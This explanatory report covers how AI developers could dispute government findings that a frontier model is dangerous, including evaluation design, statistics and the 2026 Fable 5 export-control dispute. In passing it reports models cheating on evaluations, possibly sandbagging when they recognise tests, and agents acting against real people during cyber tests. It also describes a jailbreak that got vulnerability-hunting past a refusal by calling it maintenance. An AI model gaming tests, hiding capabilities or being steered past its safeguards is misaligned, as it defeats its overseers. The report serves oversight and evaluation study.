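# How AI developers can contest a government's finding that a frontier model is dangerous before release

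## What does it mean to contest a finding that a model is dangerous?

Companies that build the most powerful AI systems now often let government bodies test new models before release. The testers look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that someone could use to cause severe harm, such as planning cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Sometimes a government tells a developer that a model it is ready to release is too dangerous. Contesting that finding means disputing it through a process in which the developer can see the evidence, repeat the tests, question the testers, and take the matter to someone who had no part in the finding.

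OpenAI came close to this position in June 2026, when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, referring to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. Government testers then examined the model further, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the company announced a public launch for July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)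 described this as a green light, but a White House official disputed that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

That reply matters to a developer that wants to contest a finding, because a request is not a formal decision, and a company can hardly appeal a decision that the government does not admit to having made. By contrast, Anthropic disputed a binding order over its own models that same month and, as Fortune (2026) reported, had no choice but to take them offline.

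### What goes into a finding

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US bills often define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, along with cost or revenue. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Computation is fairly easy to add up and hard to dispute. Under the current US executive order, officials instead go by what a model can do in cyber operations. Someone has to measure that, so a developer might dispute the label itself.

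A capability evaluation is a test or series of tests that measures what a model can do. One such evaluation, DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government's testing center, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

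A score like that is not enough to show that a model is dangerous. Uplift matters more, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with what is already available. A model could do well on a chemistry exam without bringing a novice much closer to a weapon. Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the assessor's effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. An assessor who allows ten attempts and supplies hacking tools may find an ability that one plain question would miss.

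A threshold is the level of capability at which a test result triggers some consequence. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, did not cross the company's Cyber Critical threshold. In tests involving the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself "under the conditions tested". With more computing time or better tools, another assessor might get a complete exploit out of the same model. OpenAI and the unnamed source may also both have been right, since OpenAI compared Sol with a company threshold and the source compared it with Mythos.

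Safeguards are the measures that stop users from reaching a dangerous capability. OpenAI said that for GPT-5.6 it trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, ran automatic filters over the output as the model generated it, and reviewed accounts with suspicious activity. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards. It is called universal if it unlocks a wide range of prohibited uses and narrow if it unlocks only a few. OpenAI said it spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised chip) on automated attacks to search for universal jailbreaks. Because this is OpenAI's account of its own defences, a government assessor has reason to test them independently.

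### Who tests, and who can stop a release

Most of the government bodies that test models have no power to stop a release.

The main civilian assessor in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models by agreement with their developers, who can withdraw at any time. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI has no subpoena power and no authority to delay or block a release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs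 now let the US government test their models*.

CAISI's independence from the White House is also in doubt. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, two anonymous former officials said CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, though some people saw benefits in the change, such as more prominence and funding for the center. A developer whose model was found dangerous would worry instead that the finding came from politics rather than testing.

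Separately, under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", the official label for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The evidence comes from a classified benchmarking process. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access, but they cannot opt out of the assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The label alone does not stop a release.

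On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs the technology that foreigners may receive, to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In practice, this forced Anthropic to take the models off the market. CAISI is part of the same department, so a company that gives it a model for voluntary testing is dealing with a department that also has binding power under export-control law.

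The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. But AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observed in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI meant its evaluations as early warnings and that developers would still decide whether to release their models. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its recommendations, which are not law, include giving that power to a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

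Of the four bodies, only the EU AI Office belongs to an institution that can act on its evaluations, the European Commission. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and fine a provider that does not comply. A developer contesting a finding therefore faces a clearer and more powerful opponent.

With a finding in hand, a government has roughly five options, provided that its law allows them:

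- It can designate the model, which attaches a label and whatever duties go with that label.
- It can delay the release. A bill before the US Congress, the American AI Security Act, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model and a possible 30 more, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported.
- It can attach conditions. The list of approved partners for GPT-5.6 worked like one, although OpenAI accepted it on request, and under the American AI Security Act a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.
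- It can refuse release altogether, which is among the powers that the Commons committee wants for its proposed regulator.
- It can recall a model that people already use. This works only while the developer controls the copies, and the committee heard that nobody can reliably recall some models after wide copying and distribution.

The right way to contest a finding depends on the measure the government imposes. A company can wait for a slow review of a designation, at least if the designation carries few duties, but a 30-day delay in release may well end before any tribunal has read the filings.

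### The six parts of a contest

A full contest has six parts. A government can grant some of them and withhold others.

1. Notice with reasons. The government tells the developer what it found, which threshold the model crossed and what it intends to do. "The model wrote a working exploit for this browser in four of twenty attempts" would give a company something to answer. "Mythos-like" gives it very little.
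2. Disclosure of evidence. The developer sees the material behind the conclusion, including the prompts, the model's full outputs, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Governments have a respectable reason to hold some of this back. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is to say that they learn the particular questions, and a test that has leaked in this way no longer measures much.
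3. Retest. The developer or a neutral body repeats the government's test under agreed conditions. The parties have to settle which version of the model to use, with which safeguards, and how much elicitation to allow.
4. Questioning of assessors. The developer puts questions to the people who ran or judged the test, about their methods, their competence and any interest they have in the outcome.
5. An independent decision-maker. Somebody who neither ran the test nor imposed the restriction decides who is right.
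6. Appeal. Another body can review that decision. Some appeals reopen the facts, while others ask only whether the decision-maker stayed within the law and had a reasonable basis. The narrower kind is of limited use to a developer whose complaint is that the test went wrong.

By this measure, OpenAI had a partial contest over GPT-5.6. The model underwent more testing and OpenAI's experts were available, but according to Axios, the officials asked the questions and the company answered them. Axios mentioned no independent decision-maker or appeal.

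While a developer contests a finding, the government may keep an interim hold on the model, which restricts its release until the dispute ends. In a market where competitors release new models every few weeks, the hold may harm the developer more than the final ruling does.

Hearings come in two main forms. In a paper hearing, the parties answer the evidence only in writing. In a trial-type hearing, witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination, and the decision-maker must decide on the record alone, so it cannot rely on material the parties had no chance to answer.

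Suppose that a government reports that a model broke into a simulated bank network, and the developer suspects that someone had left a password in a file on the test machine. In a paper hearing, the developer writes that the model appears from the logs to have already had the password. The assessor writes back that staff followed the standard set-up, and the official in charge must choose between the two statements. In a trial-type hearing, the developer's lawyer can question the engineer who built the machine, under oath, about what files were on it and who checked them. This is more likely to uncover the password, but it takes longer, costs more and may expose details of the test. If the government had disclosed a full copy of the test machine at the start, the developer could have checked the files itself, and cross-examination would have been unnecessary.

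### Three disputes that are easy to confuse

A restriction on a model may rest on three separate claims: that the model has a dangerous capability, that its safeguards fail to contain that capability, and that the law allows the government to act. A developer who answers one of these claims has not answered the other two.

Testing for a dangerous capability means finding out what the model can do without its safeguards, so developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened. A company cannot rebut the result of such a test by pointing to its filters. It would have to show, for instance, that the exploit did not work, that the test gave away the answer, or that a novice could have done the same with a search engine.

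Whether the safeguards contain the capability is a question about the product users would get. This was part of the disagreement over Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic built it as a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, but the government did not accept that this made it a safer model, Tom's Hardware reported. The useful evidence is how broad the jailbreaks are, how much skill they take and how quickly the developer can close them. One test can produce evidence about both capability and safeguards, which makes it easy to quote the wrong number. For example, the 67% on DualChem measures skill at chemistry, but Scale's finding that models still answered in most cases when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use is evidence about safeguards.

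Whether officials have legal authority to restrict a model hardly depends on whether they are right about its danger, except where a statute requires a certain level of danger before they can act. Executive Order 14409, for example, does not authorize mandatory licensing, but the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export-control law, so an argument about the order would not have removed that restriction. A developer that wins only on the law may get its model released, but the technical finding stays unanswered, and the government can try to act on it again under another statute.

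## Which parts of the technical evidence can be disputed?

An assessor who declares a model dangerous usually starts from a much narrower result, such as the number of successful attacks on a simulated network. Going from that result to a finding of danger requires several assumptions, and a developer can dispute any of them, though some disputes are far more promising than others. The assessor assumes that the tested version resembles the one people will use, and that the test brought out what the model can really do, with its safeguards in the right state. The assessor also assumes that the scoring counted the right things and that the result wasn't due to chance. Finally, the finding assumes that nothing already available can do what the model did, and that success in the test means harm outside it.

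In spring 2026 the British institute AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that imitates a company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over the network completely, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model reached the end in 6 of 10.

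### The version tested

The two results come from different checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its development. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, traced a public disagreement about Mythos Preview to this difference. Some people had argued that the model was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. This was true of an early checkpoint that some evaluators had used, but Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger one from April.

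A developer should therefore ask which version the assessor tested. If the developer has since retrained the model to remove the ability in question, the old result is weak evidence about the model it wants to release. Without such retraining, the objection may well backfire. AISI warned that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates, and in this case the later one scored higher. The assessor can also point out that the developer chose which checkpoint to send.

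The developer can easily end this dispute by handing over the release version and asking for another test. When the research non-profit METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a version METR called "railfree".

### Elicitation

A developer whose model is found dangerous will probably argue that the assessor gave it more help than a real attacker would. AISI, for example, allowed up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that AISI's cyber tests also tell the model whether it has completed the task.

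A model's score can depend heavily on its token budget and on whether it gets feedback. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they were not.

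A developer could fairly object to a chemistry test that gives the model feedback based on an answer key, since a real user of a chemistry chatbot has no answer key. The objection is weaker for network attacks, because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. An intruder could also afford the token budget. The Decoder reported that a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose files anyone can download.

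The assessor can go further and argue that it gave the model too little help. The first Mythos checkpoint was still improving when it reached the 100-million limit. Supporting software can make an even larger difference. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on how far each could get through a network intrusion without it. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points to Mythos's 80. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen gave it a harness, which connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting AI attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results.

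McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. Performance at the largest budgets indicates what a well-funded group could do, and performance at the smallest indicates what an amateur could do. I think this is the most useful concession for a developer to seek, because officials would then have to say what kind of attacker they are worried about.

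### Safeguards on or off

AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's safety classifiers, the filters that detect prohibited use, when it ran a cyber challenge on the model in July 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. OpenAI could reasonably object if an official cited such a run as evidence of what ordinary users can get from the model.

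The assessor's best reply is that safeguards are less dependable than the underlying capability. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, but a related model tuned for cyber work carried it out. A refusal in one configuration is therefore poor evidence that another will refuse. If the developer plans to make the model downloadable, the result without safeguards is the one that counts, because users can remove the safeguards, as AISI notes.

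For a model that stays on the company's own servers, the developer can ask for a second test with the release safeguards on. The two sides would still have to agree on how severe any jailbreak was.

### The scoring rule

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The same set of runs produced three very different estimates:

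| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A developer would defend the standard rule by arguing that a model that gets hold of the answer has not done the work. An official worried about hacking could reply that getting around a test environment also takes skill, and that criminals do not follow rules. Both arguments are reasonable, so an assessor should choose the rule before seeing the results.

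METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A sceptic could question METR's reliance on scores supplied by the developer. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

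AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating attempts by every model it checked. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, since AISI's automated monitor may have missed cases. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results. This is decent evidence that the three Mythos successes were genuine, but a developer could still ask to read their transcripts.

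The choice of scoring method can change how exceptional a model looks, even when nobody cheats. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Their scores are 69% and 50% if each step earns credit, but 30% and zero if only a complete takeover counts, which makes Mythos stand out far more.

### Sampling error

Ten attempts is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10, the exact interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with the lowest rate in that range would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and a model with the highest rate would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

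These intervals overlap widely, but Fisher's exact test compares the two checkpoints more directly. Together they had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, the 9 successes would be equally likely to fall on any 9 of the 20 attempts. Of the 167,960 possible arrangements, 62,120 split the successes at least as unevenly as three and six. The two-sided p-value is therefore 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37, which means that two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

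So the data do not show that the later checkpoint is better at this attack, but they do show that Mythos Preview can complete it, because one genuine success is enough to establish that. Even the bottom of the first interval would not help a developer much. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about half the time.

The same calculation applies to comparisons between different companies' models. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so results on this range alone do not establish that the later Mythos checkpoint is better than GPT-5.5 either. An official who wants to restrict a model for being "Mythos-like" needs more evidence than a comparison this small.

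AISI also has evidence from a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first Mythos checkpoint failed to complete and the later one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's post did not say how many attempts the first checkpoint made. If it also made ten, the p-value for that range alone is about 0.21, and an exact test that combines both ranges gives about 0.07. The combined result is suggestive but does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold. Both sides would probably learn more from records of how far each run got than from the number of completed runs.

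They could also pay for more runs. An assessor needs roughly 50 attempts with each version to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one. A hundred runs at $85 each would cost $8,500. Even if Mythos costs several times as much to run, the total would be small compared with the cost of a delayed release.

However, more runs on the same range would not show whether the model can attack a different network. The intervals above reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at one task. AISI's estimates of how long a cyber task models can handle have a similar problem, because they depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

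### Comparison with what is already available

A developer may accept that its model has the capability but argue that restricting the model would achieve little, because people can get the same help elsewhere. The strength of this argument depends partly on how soon other models can offer that help. According to The Decoder, AISI found that downloadable models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones, with GLM-5.2 roughly matching Opus 4.5. AISI added that it may have slightly underestimated the downloadable models because it had not tuned them for the tests.

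A developer therefore has a strong argument if its model only matches GLM-5.2, but not if the model is well ahead, because the assessor can then say that the delay itself is valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

For the comparison to be fair, both models need the same token budget and equally good tools. A developer could cite Booz Allen's result for Sonnet 5 to show that a lesser model with a harness is already as dangerous as Mythos. The assessor could answer that the developer's own model might also improve with a harness, and ask to test that combination.

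### From a test to harm in the world

AISI's ranges are easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once someone had gained access to them.

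A developer can hold officials to that narrower conclusion. The assessor can reply that many real organisations are weakly defended, and that Mythos also took control of the defended network in Booz Allen's test. Booz Allen's evidence on real software is less clear. Its report says that all nine frontier models tested on a previously unseen flaw in a large software library scored zero, but also that Anthropic's frontier models spotted the flaw. The Next Web noted that the report does not reconcile the two statements.

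In biology, researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people a model and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices over eight weeks. They worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, and one also had frontier models with their safety classifiers off.

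Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the evidence from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from about a quarter less likely to more than 2.5 times as likely.

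A developer could cite the main result, which showed no significant benefit from AI, and the upper limit of 2.62. It could add that both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. An assessor could cite the estimated 85.5% probability that AI helps, and point out that the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial was also too small to rule out much, since it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

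The age of the models also favours the assessor. Most dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, so the developer of a late-2026 model cannot rely on them to show that its model is safe. But the assessor cannot use this trial to show that newer models are dangerous either.

Even if both sides accepted 1.4 as the right figure, they could still disagree about whether the model was dangerous, because experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice is too much. Another experiment cannot settle that, and a government that restricts a model on this basis should say what level of uplift it considers unacceptable.

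### Why a failed test is weak proof of safety

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but failures, however many, only limit how high its success rate is likely to be. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would still have extended to 31%. An assessor would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and that result would apply only to the same task under the same conditions.

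Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, shows how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. The first Mythos checkpoint failed to complete the range, but the next one did. AISI had cautioned that the first failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and coding sessions as tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, not how often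 it considers the question unprompted or whether it acts on its suspicion.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but the study found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

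*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions (its alignment), because the model's output so often identified the tests as tests.

An assessor can challenge a clean test result by arguing that the model may have known it was being tested. But if that possibility were enough to discount a result, no developer could rely on a test that its model had passed. The developer can reasonably ask for evidence that awareness affected this particular result, such as a passage in which the model reasons about failing on purpose. It can also offer the assessor access to the model's internal workings. Hua and colleagues, whose work is cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

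Evaluation awareness is much less useful for disputing a model's success on a test. A model that recognises a test may hide a skill or cheat, but recognising the test cannot give it a skill it lacks. Once the assessor has ruled out cheating and faults in the test, the success remains valid evidence that the model has the skill.

### Repeating the test

Many of these disputes would be shorter if an outsider could repeat the evaluation. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, says that reproducibility failures are most common among the most consequential claims. Its standards would cover both claims that a model has a dangerous capability and claims that it lacks one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks evaluators to report how far different graders agree, how well a simulation matches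 reality and why they chose their measure of success. It argues that evaluators overstate the precision of current tests of AI agents, though it does not dismiss those tests.

Even a careful assessor may be unable to run the same test twice. In summer 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took unauthorised action against real people, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that most evaluation work could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and changes to evaluation design. If a model now scores lower than it did in the spring, the new environment may be the reason. The assessor could check by running an older model in the new environment and comparing its scores. Secret test items also make a test harder to repeat exactly.

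Developers are partly responsible for thin evidence. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a connection that limits how much they can run (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A company that gave testers only a few days of restricted access is in a poor position to object to a sample of ten, unless it offers the time and computing power for a larger one.

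## What happened when the United States acted on disputed evidence about Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, the US government for the first time forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model, based on evidence that the developer disputed. The Commerce Department sent its order on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Although this dispute came after release, it shows what a pre-release dispute could look like, because the two sides would have had much the same argument if the problem had come to light a week earlier.

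### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

US officials knew that Fable 5 was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had approved the release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and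 the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* made the weaker claim that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that it had not objected. Neither source mentioned a written approval, which Anthropic could have cited when the government ordered the suspension three days after launch.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while stress-testing the model that week. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it that day but stressed that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him. Axios reported that at least five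 more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him a letter was coming, and it arrived at 5:21 p.m.

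This was an is-informed letter, a private letter in which Commerce tells a company that it needs an export licence for a stated item. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out. Willison (2026), a programmer who was running a script to detect when access ended, recorded losing his at 9:59 p.m. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

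Reuters saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and reported that he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg also saw the letter but reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both reports can be true if he named the danger without giving evidence for it, which is how Anthropic described the letter.

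### The two accounts

Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had also reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process, but said this order did not meet that standard. It argued that if a flaw of this size justified a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model.

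Officials gave a different account. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in a post that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honor the recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

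The accounts of the timing don't necessarily conflict. Officials may well have argued with Anthropic for hours and also set a 90-minute deadline. But they first contacted the company on Friday, so it had less than a day before the letter came.

The disagreement about danger was over Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, but denied that Amazon's bypass gave people access to that ability.

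It's less clear whether the government had checked Amazon's claim before it acted. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) attributes the concerns to NSA reviewers as well as Amazon executives. Neither account gives the prompts, the number of attempts or the results. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so any check in between took about a day at most. That may be enough time to reproduce a known technique, but it leaves little for a careful comparison with other models, which was the point Anthropic disputed.

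The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had damaged trust by widening access to Mythos. Unnamed sources also told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. Nolan noted that it was unclear what evidence the government had for this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If worries like these drove the decision, completely refuting Amazon's report might not have changed it.

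### Was the bypass dangerous?

Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, which Anthropic had given her privately to get her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

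Moussouris concluded that this was normal defensive work and should never have triggered an export control. She added that the paper contained no new vulnerabilities in real code and that the government had misread it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

Moussouris knew the subject well, having helped to negotiate exemptions for defensive security work from an international export-control agreement and served on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But that experience also gave her a settled view of such controls, and Anthropic had picked her. According to Fortune (2026), an unnamed source suggested to Axios that the choice of Moussouris might have raised tensions and prompted the order. An expert whom both sides had agreed on would have been more credible. Nearly 80 security executives and experts also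 signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their signatures are little evidence of what it showed.

Anthropic published its own comparison on June 30, reporting that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its June 12 statement. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

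If these results are right, the output in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and did not publish the number of attempts or the token budgets. The bigger weakness is that flaws this easy to exploit can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. If Haiku 4.5 can exploit the flaw, the exercise shows very little about what the same bypass would get out of Fable 5 on a harder target.

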